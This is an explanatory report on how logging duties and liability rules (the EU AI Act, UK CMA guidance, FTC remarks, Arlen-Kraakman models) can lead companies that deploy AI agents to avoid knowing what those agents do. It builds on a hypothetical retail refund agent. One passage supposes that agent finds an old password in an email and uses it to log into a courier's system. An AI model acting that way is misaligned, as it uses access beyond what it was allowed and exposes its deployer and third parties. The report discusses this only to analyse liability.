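# How audit logging and traceability duties can push AI deployers to avoid knowing what their agents do

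## What must deployers record, and who answers for an agent's acts?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, changing files or moving money, rather than only producing text for a person to read. The deployer is the company or public body that uses an agent in its own work. The provider, which American sources usually call the "developer", is the company that builds the agent or sells it under its own name. An agent's software can keep a log, which is an automatic, time-stamped record of the instructions the agent received, the actions it took and the permissions it had. Good logs give traceability, the ability to follow an outcome back to the agent, the instruction and the person or company behind it.

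Lawmakers and regulators have begun to ask companies for records of what their AI agents do, and to hold the companies responsible for those acts. These policies can conflict, because the records a company keeps may later help clear it or be used against it. Some companies may decide they would rather not know, and so log little, leave the logs unread, or let a vendor hold them. Economists and psychologists call this strategic ignorance. The temptation to avoid knowing depends first on what the law makes a deployer record and on who pays when the agent gets something wrong.

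### One refund, one log entry

A hypothetical online retailer sells kitchen goods in Britain, the European Union and California. It buys an AI agent from a software vendor to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the returns policy, and either refunds the customer or explains why it will not.

The retailer normally accepts returns for 30 days. For orders placed in November and December it promised customers 60. Staff set the agent up in May, and nobody added the Christmas extension afterwards. On 14 January a customer asks to return an £85 kettle bought 41 days earlier, and the agent refuses. A reasonably full log entry for that refusal would look like this:

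| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 January, 10:42:07 |
| Instruction | From the retailer: settle refund requests under the returns policy. From the customer: take back a kettle, price £85 |
| Authorized by | The head of customer service, who approved the task and its limits in May |
| Permission | Read orders and messages; pay refunds of up to £200 without human approval |
| Action | Compared the order date with the policy: 41 days against a limit of 30. Declined |
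| Result | Customer informed, no payment made, case closed |

The retailer's accounts would show none of this, because no money moved. Without the log, the only trace of the mistake would be whatever the customer remembers or saved. Even the log entry looks fine on its own, since it records a refusal and a reason. Someone has to compare it with the Christmas promise to find the mistake, and count similar refusals to learn how large the problem is. If 400 customers are refused in the same way over goods at the same price, the retailer is holding £34,000 that it owes them.

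### Recording, looking and reporting

Terms like "audit trail" and "traceability" tend to blur together three duties that a company can meet or fail separately. A duty to record requires the company to create and keep a log. A duty to look requires that someone skilled enough to notice a problem read the log or watch the agent's work in some other way. A duty to report requires the company to tell an outsider, such as the provider, a regulator or the customer, what it found.

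The retailer could store every entry for years and never open one. Its staff could also sample 50 conversations a week, find the Christmas error, fix it and tell nobody. A supervisor could watch the agent live and keep no record, which would be real oversight but very hard to prove afterwards. The duties also place different burdens on the company. Storing records is cheap. Checking on the agent takes staff time, and the company learns what the agent did. Reporting passes that knowledge to people who may use it against the company.

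British consumer guidance gives businesses a duty to check what their AI agents do, but not much of a duty to record it. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, asks businesses to check regularly that an agent is behaving as intended and complying with the law, and to keep a human actively checking its decisions. In one of its examples, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review a refund agent's exchanges with customers. If the agent is not always taking an extended returns policy into account, the business should quickly refine the prompts and workflows.

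That is almost exactly the kettle case. But the guidance sets no log format or retention period, and includes no instruction to notify the CMA or review the old refusals. The law firm RPC points out in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that the guidance is not legally binding. The consumer law behind it is binding, however, and the CMA warns of fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

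Other British regulators have come closer to asking for records. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the CMA works with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications, had published a paper on agentic AI by the spring of 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), reads the paper as saying that agents need to produce auditable records and that human involvement in significant decisions has to be more than rubber-stamping. The firm also reads it as saying that agents should get personal data only on a need-to-know basis, in line with the data minimisation principle in UK privacy law. That principle plausibly applies to logs too. A log of refund conversations is full of names, addresses and complaints, so a retailer may have a respectable reason to keep less of it, which makes it harder for outsiders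 to tell when the real reason is a bad one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets the most detailed logging duties for deployers. These duties cover only the systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically over their whole lifetime. The relevant events are those that help people identify risks or substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, or help the deployer monitor it in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the Act sets minimum log contents, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. It leaves the fields open for other systems, so a log could plausibly comply without the "authorized by" line in the table above,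 which links the agent's act to a person.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs, "to the extent such logs are under their control", for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law (data protection law in particular) provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, with the same qualification about control. A customer in England has six years to sue for breach of contract, so a deployer that deletes its logs after six months may have none left when the claim arrives.

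Because of the qualification about control, a deployer may have little to keep if the vendor hosts the agent and stores its logs. The provider's own duty under Article 19 should mean that somebody has the logs, but the company that must monitor the system then does not hold the record of what the system did.

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

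The trigger "reason to consider" is at least partly objective, since a company can have reason to suspect something without anyone there having thought about it. "Identified" is much closer to actual knowledge, so a deployer that never looks will identify few incidents and have few to report. The duty to monitor is supposed to prevent this, but Article 26(5) sets no frequency or sample size and relies on the provider's instructions. Bas Hennis, of the training firm Future Prep, notes in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (2026) that the deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That helps, but even a competent person with authority may have only an hour a week to review 10,000 log entries. Breaches of Article 26 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller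 firms.

These rules cover only some agents. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses that include safety components in critical infrastructure, exam scoring, CV-sorting software, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and biometric identification. It does not list refunds or most of the other work that companies now give to office agents, such as merging customer records, answering queries, booking travel or drafting invoices. The kettle retailer would therefore have logging duties under the Act for an agent that sorts job applications, but not for the agent that handles its refunds.

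An agent can become high-risk later. If the retailer also had its refund agent assess which customers are creditworthy enough to pay by instalments, that task would be close to credit scoring. Hennis points out that under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can become its provider and take on the provider's heavier duties.

The duties have not started, even for high-risk systems. They were due on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and education. Industry and member states objected that the technical standards were not ready, and EU lawmakers postponed the duties in the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated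 products, such as medical devices or toys.

The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems on the EU market before December 2027 come under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Cooley adds that once one unit of a type and model is lawfully on the market, its maker can keep selling further units free of the new duties as long as the design stays materially unchanged. So a company that buys a CV sorter in November 2027 and doesn't modify it might never owe the logging duties for it. Makers of AI agents replace the underlying model every few months, and it is unclear whether that counts as a substantial modification. If it does, the exemption will expire quickly for agents; otherwise it could cover a great deal.

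### Whose act was it?

An agent has no legal personality, so it cannot own money and nobody can sue it. In law, attribution means treating the agent's act as the act of a particular person or company. Without it, the customer with the kettle has no one to claim from.

California's AB 316 blocks one way of escaping attribution. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The plaintiff must still prove an ordinary claim, and the defendant can still contest causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or point to someone else's fault. In a California court, the retailer could not argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that the vendor's software had misread a correctly written policy, which it would need the log to show.

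The clearest federal statement so far came from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they had wills of their own. As Zweifel-Keegan reports the argument in *A view from DC*, such language is an attempt to protect companies from liability for results they caused, because no one blames a tool for doing the job a person gave it. Some companies had described systems acting beyond human control. According to Hennis's account of the Reuters report, Ferguson answered that later reviews of the audit trails had shown those systems following their instructions.

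Accounts differ on whom Ferguson was addressing. According to Hennis, Reuters took him to mean the developers who instruct agents. *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, presented the remarks as setting a limit for businesses that use agents. Hennis thinks the reasoning applies to whoever gave the instruction, often the deploying company's own staff, and this seems the most sensible reading. Zweifel-Keegan goes further and sees a "de facto federal standard" under which companies will need unalterable logs of who authorized each task, with what permissions and limits. That is probably too strong, since conference remarks set no retention period and no penalty for having no log. But they do indicate where FTC investigators will look first, and by the time Zweifel-Keegan wrote, the agency had reportedly opened a formal investigation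 into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR over incidents with agents.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe. Experts doubt that existing US law covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions, and members of Congress are drafting bills. Ferguson's tool analogy works well for the kettle case, where the agent did what its setup implied, but less well where nobody gave the instruction in any ordinary sense.

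British regulators compare an agent to an employee, whereas Ferguson treats it as a tool. The CMA tells companies that they answer for what an agent does as they would for an employee, even if someone else designed or supplied it. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement by the CMA and its three fellow regulators on 30 October 2026, covers how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents, which act for individual people. In a joint letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) members set out what they expect of firms that bring such products to market. The statement applies to the retailer mostly when it deals with a customer's agent, for example one asking for a refund, and the record is then split between two companies. The March guidance is still the relevant document for the retailer's own agent.

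### Four kinds of liability

When an agent's act is attributed to a company, whether the company has to pay depends on the kind of liability. The same refund agent's acts can fall under several kinds in one week.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm even if it was not careless. The retailer promised refunds for 60 days and the customer asked for one on day 41, so under English contract law the retailer owes the £85, however carefully it chose and tested the agent. The revised EU Product Liability Directive also imposes strict liability for defective software, but only for injuries and damage to private property or data, so it doesn't cover a refused refund.

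Vicarious liability makes one party, usually an employer, liable for wrongs committed by someone acting for it. If a human clerk had deceived the customer about the returns policy to keep the refund figures down, the retailer would normally have to pay even if it had trained the clerk well. But the doctrine requires a wrongdoer whom the law recognises as a person, and an AI agent is not one. A court would have to extend the doctrine or treat the agent's act as the company's own. The CMA's comparison with employees leads to a similar result in consumer law, but doesn't settle whether vicarious liability covers AI agents.

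Under negligence law, the retailer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the agent sends one customer's address and order history to a stranger. The parties will then argue about whether the retailer had tested the agent on mixed-up orders, why it had let the agent see so much customer data, and how often it had reviewed the agent's messages. Nearly all the evidence on those points is in the log and in the notes of whoever read it.

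Knowledge-based liability applies only to a defendant who knew the relevant fact or intended the act. US hacking law is a current concern. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026 that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to the acts of agents. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. Suppose the refund agent needs proof of delivery, finds an old password in an email and uses it to log in to the courier's system. No manager at the retailer intended that. If nobody opened the log, a prosecutor has little evidence of knowledge or intent, unless a court is willing to treat the failure to look as a kind of knowledge. The case is much stronger if a manager read the entry on Monday and left the agent running until Friday.

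### The same file in two hands

If the retailer in the kettle example had kept complete records, its lawyer would find in the log a lawful instruction, the name of the manager who approved it, a £200 cap that the agent never exceeded, and evidence that a reviewer sampled conversations every Friday. These records would suggest that the retailer was careful and its software made a mistake.

The customers' lawyer opens the same log, which shows that by the third week of January the agent had refused 60 people whose orders were within the promised period. The log recorded the time, reason and order date for each refusal, and the Friday reviewer had opened four of the 60 entries. This is evidence that the retailer held records showing the refusals were wrong and still kept the money.

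Both lawyers' readings are accurate. Hennis describes the deployer's share of responsibility as the tasks it gave the agent, the systems and credentials the agent could reach, who approved that scope, and who was watching. A good log records nearly all of this. In May, when the retailer's managers decide how much the agent will log and who will read it, they cannot know which of the two lawyers will find the file more useful.

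## When does keeping a log raise a company's expected liability?

The retailer's managers can estimate how likely the company is to have to pay for a harm. Expected liability is that probability multiplied by the amount it would pay. Monitoring an agent can both raise and lower the probability. For some companies, the net effect is higher expected liability, even when monitoring is free and makes the agent safer.

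### Fewer harms, better evidence

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argues that monitoring employees can raise a company's expected liability for crimes they commit at work. Under the traditional American rule, the company is strictly liable for those crimes. Monitoring deters some employees, so the company is liable for fewer crimes. But it rarely stops everyone, and it produces evidence of the crimes that still happen. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, call the first result the "deterrent effect" and the second the "liability enhancement effect". If the second is larger, a company that cares only about profit won't monitor.

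The main example is a securities firm that tapes its brokers' phone calls to catch those who mislead customers. The tapes deter some fraud and preserve evidence of the rest. In a real case, the US government used the trading firm Princeton Newport's own records to work out that an employee might have traded illegally, and later found evidence against the firm itself in its documents and taped calls.

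In Arlen and Kraakman's numerical example, five employees commit a wrong if nobody monitors, and the authorities catch each one with a probability of one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If the firm monitors, only three employees commit the wrong, but the authorities catch each one with a probability of one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring prevents two wrongs but raises the firm's expected fines by half, before counting the cost of monitoring. The size of the fine doesn't affect this comparison because it multiplies both sides.

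All this assumes that outsiders can get at what the firm learns. Arlen and Kraakman think they often can. Prosecutors who suspect wrongdoing can subpoena company records, and American companies can't refuse by invoking a right against self-incrimination. Some statutes also provide bounties for people who report wrongdoing. The more likely the information is to get out, the worse the liability enhancement effect becomes, though the information doesn't have to get out every time.

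Some safety measures avoid the problem. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish "policing measures", which make a wrong more likely to be detected, from "preventive measures", which make it harder to commit without changing the chance of detection. The £200 cap on the refund agent's payments is mostly preventive. It reduces the damage the agent can do and gives a customer's lawyer very little evidence to use. So a strictly liable deployer has good reason to spend money on permission limits but may still skimp on logs.

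Arlen and Kraakman wrote about deliberate wrongdoing, but they say their basic conclusions also hold for accidental harm where the law imposes strict liability, although the right size of penalty may differ. Their conclusions could therefore apply to a misconfigured refund agent if the company is strictly liable for the harm the agent causes.

### The condition for looking

The argument fits in one line. Let p₀ be the probability that the agent causes a harm when nobody monitors it, and p₁ the probability when the company keeps logs and reads them. Let q₀ and q₁ be the probabilities, without and with monitoring, that the company has to pay once a harm has happened. F is the penalty, including any damages, and c is the cost of monitoring. Not looking costs the company p₀q₀F on average, and looking costs p₁q₁F + c. Looking therefore pays only if:

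(p₀q₀ − p₁q₁)F > c

Suppose the refund agent could do $10 million of harm by sending a large batch of customer records to strangers, and the penalty is also $10 million. These figures and the others below are invented.

| | Not looking | Looking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm in a year | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of paying if it happens | 20% | 60% |
| Expected harm to customers | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
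| Expected penalty | $200,000 | $360,000 |
| Cost of monitoring | $0 | $50,000 |
| **Total cost to the company** | **$200,000** | **$410,000** |

Monitoring costs the company $50,000 and prevents $400,000 of expected harm, but it leaves the company $210,000 worse off. Expected liability falls by $80,000 because the harm becomes rarer (four percentage points × 20% × $10 million), but rises by $240,000 because the remaining harm becomes easier to prove (6% × 40 percentage points × $10 million). That net increase of $160,000, plus the $50,000 for monitoring, accounts for the company's loss.

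If a legislator responded to bad record-keeping by doubling the penalty, the company would have even more reason to avoid looking, because the cost of not looking would rise to $400,000 and the cost of looking to $770,000. Making the monitoring free wouldn't fix the problem either. At the original penalty, looking would still cost $360,000, while not looking would cost $200,000.

Monitoring can still lower the company's expected costs if it makes the agent much safer. In this example, monitoring triples the chance of paying when harm occurs, so harm has to become less than a third as likely before the expected penalty falls. To also cover the $50,000 cost of monitoring, the chance of harm has to drop from 10% to below 2.5%. If reading the logs let staff get it down to 2%, the company's total expected cost would be $170,000, less than without monitoring, so it would monitor without any change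 in the law.

Even then, the company would probably monitor too little. Arlen and Kraakman give a second example in which monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to two and raises the chance of detecting each one from one in five to one in three. The company's expected fines fall from one fine to two-thirds of a fine. If the fine is three times the harm, to make up for the two in three wrongs that escape detection, the company saves an amount equal to the harm from one wrong, while society avoids the harm from three.

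### Changing the sums

The table below varies the rules or the circumstances and keeps the other figures as they were.

| Change | Not looking | Looking |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $410,000 |
| Chance of paying without logs rises to 60% | $600,000 | $410,000 |
| Penalty 70% lower for companies that log and report | $200,000 | $158,000 |
| Composite regime: $16.7 million with monitoring, $50 million without | $1,000,000 | $650,000 |

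The chance that a company without logs has to pay could rise because the harm is visible anyway, as when hundreds of customers find their addresses online, or because courts count missing logs against the company. In this example, looking becomes cheaper once that chance passes 41%. The temptation to look away should therefore be strongest for harms that outsiders rarely notice, such as the kettle refusals, where each customer lost £85 and few people sue over that amount.

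A legal duty to record can have a similar effect. If the company keeps a log but doesn't read it, it corrects nothing and the chance of harm stays at 10%, but a court can still order it to produce the log. If the log's existence raises the chance of paying for a harm to 60%, the expected cost is $600,000 if the company leaves the log unread and $410,000 if it reads it, so a company that has to keep the log anyway has a reason to read it. The duty has this effect only if outsiders are likely to obtain the log and reading it doesn't expose the company to a heavier penalty for having known.

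The discount for logging and reporting has to be large. At 50% off, looking would still cost $230,000, and the company would break even at a discount of about 58%. The company also has to prefer reporting to silence once it has found a problem. With 70% off, reporting costs $3 million for certain. Silence risks the full $10 million, so it is cheaper if the authorities have less than a 30% chance of finding out for themselves. But if the authorities are that unlikely to find out, the log hasn't added much risk. If the chance of paying stayed at 20%, looking would cost $170,000, and the company would look without any discount and fix the agent without reporting the problem.

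Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that the US federal guidelines reduce fines for companies that run compliance programs, report their own crimes and cooperate, but by too little to offset the extra risk of punishment these steps create. The percentage reductions are smallest for large firms whose managers were involved in the crime, and these are the firms whose help the government needs most.

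### The composite regime

Arlen and Kraakman prefer a composite regime, a liability rule with a high basic penalty and a reduction for companies that monitor, investigate and report. The reduced penalty is still substantial, because it equals the harm divided by the probability of detection under good monitoring. For the refund agent, that is $10 million divided by 60%, or about $16.7 million.

The penalty for a $10 million harm is $16.7 million, even for a company that did everything right, because the company pays in only 60% of cases. Its penalties therefore average $600,000 a year, which is the harm its agent can still be expected to cause. If the law let careful companies off entirely, looking would cost the retailer only $50,000, and customers would bear the $600,000 in expected harm. The retailer would then use the agent for too many tasks and spend too little on prevention, because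 it would not be paying for the accidents.

The penalty for companies that didn't monitor has to be high enough to make monitoring cheaper than not monitoring. Monitoring costs a company $650,000 under this regime. A company that doesn't monitor faces an expected penalty of 10% times 20% times the full penalty, so the full penalty must exceed $32.5 million. Arlen and Kraakman suggest setting it at the harm divided by the probability of detection without monitoring, which is $50 million here. They note that this is more than the minimum. The advantage of the higher figure is that it makes the expected penalty for not monitoring $1 million, equal to the harm the company can be expected to cause. The company then gains $350,000 by monitoring, exactly as much as society does.

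They also require that a company be better off reporting a wrong it finds. If the penalty for silence is $50 million, reporting at a cost of $16.7 million is cheaper when the authorities have more than a one in three chance of discovering the wrong on their own. If the penalty is barely above $32.5 million, that chance has to be slightly more than half.

Courts would find this theory hard to apply. They would have to estimate how often harms go undetected, which is nearly impossible to know, and decide whether a company's monitoring was good enough. Arlen and Kraakman expect judges to assess equipment such as tape recorders more easily than human effort. For an AI agent, this probably means that a court could tell whether the logs existed but would struggle to tell whether the Friday reviewer was paying attention. The threat of owing $50 million may also do little to deter a small deployer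 that cannot pay it.

Arlen and Kraakman consider a simpler rule, under which nobody may use what a company learns from its own monitoring as evidence against it. If that worked perfectly, the company's chance of paying would stay at 20% and monitoring would cost $170,000, so monitoring would be worthwhile. They doubt that companies would trust such a promise, since officials can hardly forget a wrong they know about. Some American states instead made companies' environmental audits privileged, so outsiders can't obtain them for use in any proceeding. Arlen and Kraakman object that this also protects the employee who did the dumping. That objection is weaker for AI agents, since nobody can prosecute them, but a privilege over agent logs could still stop an injured customer from proving a claim against the provider.

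### Strict liability and negligence

Shavell (1992), however, concluded in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* that strict liability leads people to learn about the risks they create exactly as much as is best for society. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) extend that analysis in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* and explain that it assumes people are indifferent to risk and have no insurance.

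The two results are compatible. In Shavell's setting, information helps people choose the right precautions but doesn't affect whether they pay for the harm they cause. If the refund agent's owner always had to pay, with or without logs, not looking would cost $1 million and looking would cost $650,000. In Arlen's argument, the perverse incentive arises because the company is strictly liable but harm often goes undetected, and looking makes detection more likely.

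Under negligence the result depends on what the court expects a careful company to know. Bajtelsmit and Thistle compare several versions of the rule:

- **Complete negligence:** failing to become informed is itself negligent, however careful the company was otherwise.
- **Unconditional negligence:** the court asks for the precautions that an informed company would take, whether or not the information was worth getting.
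- **Conditional negligence:** the court asks for those precautions only if the information was worth getting.
- **Actual information negligence:** the court asks for the precautions that made sense given what the company really knew.

The actual information rule can reward ignorance. To avoid liability, a company that learns its agent is dangerous must take expensive precautions, while one that never checks need only take the precautions suited to an average agent. Staying ignorant is cheaper whenever the average cost of care for informed companies exceeds the cost of care for an uninformed one. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe this as essentially Shavell's result for that rule.

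A complete negligence rule works much better here, because a company can't lower its standard of care by refusing to look. But courts still need evidence of what the company did, and much of it comes from the company's own monitoring. Suppose the refund agent's owner pays only if it was careless, and courts always treat not looking as careless. Not looking then costs $200,000. If courts also always accept that a company with good logs took care, looking costs only $50,000. But if the logs show lapses, such as the 56 wrongful refusals that the Friday reviewer never opened, and courts find carelessness in half the cases they hear, looking costs $230,000. Looking is cheaper only if courts find carelessness in less than about 42% of those cases. Because no company monitors perfectly, a negligence rule encourages looking only if judges are fairly forgiving toward companies whose monitoring had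 lapses.

### Insurance

Insurance can make a company better off not knowing its risks, even if detection is perfect. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, a company doesn't know whether its activity is safe and does little damage, or dangerous and does a lot. It can find out for free, and knowing helps it choose the right precautions. Under strict liability, a company that dislikes risk would always want to know if it had no insurance.

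Insurance at a fair price changes this because an uninformed company can buy cover at the average rate. If the company finds out which kind of activity it has, it may learn that it has the riskier kind and face much higher costs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this "classification risk".

Suppose half of all refund agents are dangerous, and a deployer that hasn't tested its agent pays $100,000 a year for insurance and precautions. After testing, it would pay $30,000 if the agent proved safe and $160,000 if it proved dangerous. The expected cost after testing is $95,000, which saves $5,000, but a cautious small business may well prefer a certain $100,000 to the risk of paying $160,000. A company indifferent to risk would test, so small deployers should be more likely than large ones to avoid testing.

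Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that the same thing can happen under most negligence rules. Under the conditional rule, however, learning about the risk never leaves the company worse off. Insurance makes no difference under the actual information rule, because informed and uninformed companies both meet the standards that apply to them.

They also show that a better insurance policy solves the problem under strict liability. Every customer pays the same premium, so bad news doesn't raise it. The insurer covers large losses only if the company took the precautions a dangerous activity needs. A company that learns its activity is dangerous and takes those precautions gets the extra cost back as a rebate. The insurer must be able to check the precautions and tell which companies are informed, which is hard when the product is an AI agent whose provider keeps changing the underlying model. Real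 policies also usually renew every year, and a company with a bad claims record may then pay more, so insurance doesn't entirely remove the incentive to be careful.

### Penalties that end the company

Very harsh penalties can weaken monitoring in another way. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008) begins with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose 2002 conviction for destroying documents about Enron put it out of business and left 28,000 American employees without jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

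Hamdani and Klement imagine a firm with assets of 100 and two employees, each of whom will commit an offense if nobody monitors them. Moderate monitoring has a 20% chance of preventing each offense, and extensive monitoring has a 50% chance. The government detects every offense, so there is no liability enhancement effect. They then compare the firm's expected losses under different penalties.

| Penalty | Moderate monitoring | Extensive monitoring | Gain from monitoring more |
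|---|---|---|---|
| Any offense destroys the firm | 96 | 75 | 21 |
| Fine of 50 for each offense | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Firm destroyed only if both employees offend | 64 | 25 | 39 |

The firm gains least from better monitoring when the penalty is harshest. If one offense is enough to destroy the firm, it gains nothing by preventing only the other. Even extensive monitoring leaves a 75% chance of at least one offense, so the firm saves little by paying for it. Hamdani and Klement don't claim that this always happens, since harsh penalties can work well when a firm can realistically prevent every offense.

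If the refund agent handles 1,000 cases a month and has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake in each, it will almost certainly make at least one mistake a month. Halving the error rate still leaves a 99.3% chance of at least one. A rule that banned a deployer from using agents after a single violation would barely reward that improvement. If the deployer were instead fined for each violation, halving the error rate would halve its expected fines.

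But agents' mistakes often share a cause. The 400 kettle refusals all came from one outdated instruction, and a reviewer who spotted the first could have prevented most of the rest. When errors repeat like this and each violation is fined, checking early can avoid many fines.

### Coffee's objection

These elegant models use made-up numbers. Coffee (2022), a law professor at Columbia, cites Arlen's 1994 article and Hamdani and Klement in *Crime and the Corporation* as examples of the economic critique of corporate criminal liability. He complains that such critics rely on some outdated assumptions and on others based on faith or ideology rather than real evidence.

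Coffee argues that corporate fines are too small to matter much. He cites a count by the law professor Brandon Garrett, who found that fines on public companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of their market value. A company facing fines that small has little reason to fear what its own monitoring might reveal, but also little reason to monitor. If the refund agent's penalty were only $100,000, not looking would cost $2,000 and looking would cost $53,600. The company would still not look, but mainly because of the cost of monitoring, which barely mattered before.

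F in the formula should include damage to the company's reputation as well as the fine. Coffee notes that this damage often exceeds the fine and usually comes earlier, when the scandal first becomes public. A company that finds and discloses its own wrongdoing may therefore cause this damage itself.

Companies' behavior gives the theory mixed support. Coffee reports that public companies have rushed to adopt compliance programs, which seems to contradict the claim that they prefer not to look. But a program takes little work to set up, can by some estimates cut a fine by as much as 95%, and doesn't have to find anything. Self-reporting requires handing over evidence, and Coffee finds that companies rarely do it. No company earned the sentencing credit for self-reporting between 2009 and 2012. This is roughly what we would expect if companies want lower fines but fear the evidence.

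Coffee probably overstates how rare self-reporting is, however, because the sentencing data cover only convicted companies. Arlen found that on average only about one convicted company a year had reported itself, and attributed this to a policy that the Justice Department adopted in 1999. Prosecutors now often decline to prosecute companies that report and cooperate, so many companies that come forward never appear in the data.

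The evidence that fits the theory least well comes from Eugene Soltes, a Harvard business professor whose work Coffee cites to show how much misconduct goes unpunished. Soltes studied the internal records of several large multinationals and estimated that each recorded at least two instances of misconduct a week. Companies that had stopped looking for misconduct wouldn't have such records. These companies seem to monitor quite a lot, perhaps because monitoring also catches employees who steal from the company, but tell the authorities very little.

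As further evidence for the theory, Arlen notes that crimes by public companies lasted just as long after the 1991 sentencing guidelines as before. If the guidelines had made companies look harder and report more, the crimes should have ended sooner. The unchanged duration fits the claim that the discounts were too small, but it fits equally well with compliance programs being ineffective, and Coffee says research has yet to show that they work.

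Coffee also gives a reason to think the models understate the problem by treating the company as a single, profit-maximizing decision-maker. In one of Coffee's examples, a junior manager bribes foreign officials to win business while senior managers have a vague idea that it is happening. The senior managers benefit if profits rise and are hard to prosecute, so for them "ignorance is bliss". Managers like these might avoid investigating even when doing so would save the company money.

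The objection therefore weakens the theory but doesn't refute it. Neither Arlen nor Coffee measures how much monitoring raises a real company's chance of having to pay, which is the number that matters most. There is better evidence that companies are reluctant to report misconduct than that they are reluctant to look for it. Coffee proposes heavier penalties, with leniency only for conduct that actually helps to deter crime, which is fairly close to Arlen and Kraakman's composite regime.

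### How an AI agent differs from an employee

Arlen argues that monitoring works largely by deterring employees, who commit fewer crimes when they expect to be caught and to lose their jobs or go to prison. An AI agent has no money or liberty to lose, so monitoring can make it safer only if somebody reads the log, finds the problem and changes the agent's instructions or permissions.

This removes a difficulty that Arlen and Kraakman raise about strictly liable firms. Such a firm may announce that it monitors employees without doing so, because the announcement deters misconduct while the monitoring only produces evidence against the firm. Employees can guess this and ignore the threat. A deployer has little to gain from bluffing a refund agent, and it benefits only if it actually monitors the agent.

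Keeping a log that nobody reads is especially bad for a deployer when the agent is software. A broker may behave better because a tape recorder is running, even if nobody ever listens, but logging is unlikely to make the refund agent start applying the Christmas returns policy. An unread log therefore adds evidence without preventing any mistakes, so a deployer that doesn't plan to read its logs has a reason not to keep them, unless the law requires it to.

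Recording an agent is cheap, but monitoring left the company in the original example worse off even when it was free. Cheap recording may even add to the company's expected liability, because a complete log is better evidence than a box of tapes and could push the chance of paying above 60%. If the company uses other software to read the log, the findings become part of the record too.

Agents may be much easier to correct than employees, which is the best reason for optimism. A manager who wants 50 clerks to apply a policy properly has to train and supervise all of them, and some will forget. The retailer can correct one instruction, and every copy of the agent will have it the same day. If reviewing the logs regularly leads to such fixes, the chance of harm could easily fall below the 2.5% at which reviewing them pays for itself. This is less likely when the harm comes from unpredictable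 errors in the underlying model, which the deployer can't repair.

The provider can work to reduce those errors, which raises the question of who should be liable. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) model a developer that can invest in making its AI more accurate and a user who can pay to check the AI's recommendation before acting on it. Making the user liable gives the user the right incentive to check, but gives the developer too little reason to improve the product. They conclude that making the user liable can be desirable only if it leads the user to monitor the AI. As the technology improves, checking may become unnecessary, and it may then be better to make the developer liable.

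In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the user checks before the decision, and checking leaves no record that could later count against the user. If checking can create such evidence, which is Arlen's effect, then holding the user liable may not produce the monitoring that was supposed to justify that liability. De Chiara and colleagues also examine a rule that makes the developer liable but gives the user a duty to check, and point out that such a rule can require a lot of evidence that a court can verify. For a company that runs an agent all day, most of that evidence would have to come from logs showing who reviewed the agent's work and when.

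## Does the law treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge?

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, the law treats a person who suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it as having known it. If a company tries to escape liability that depends on knowledge by not looking, the doctrine works fairly well when the company stopped looking after it became suspicious, but much less well when it arranged from the start to see very little.

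### From a secret compartment to a deep fryer

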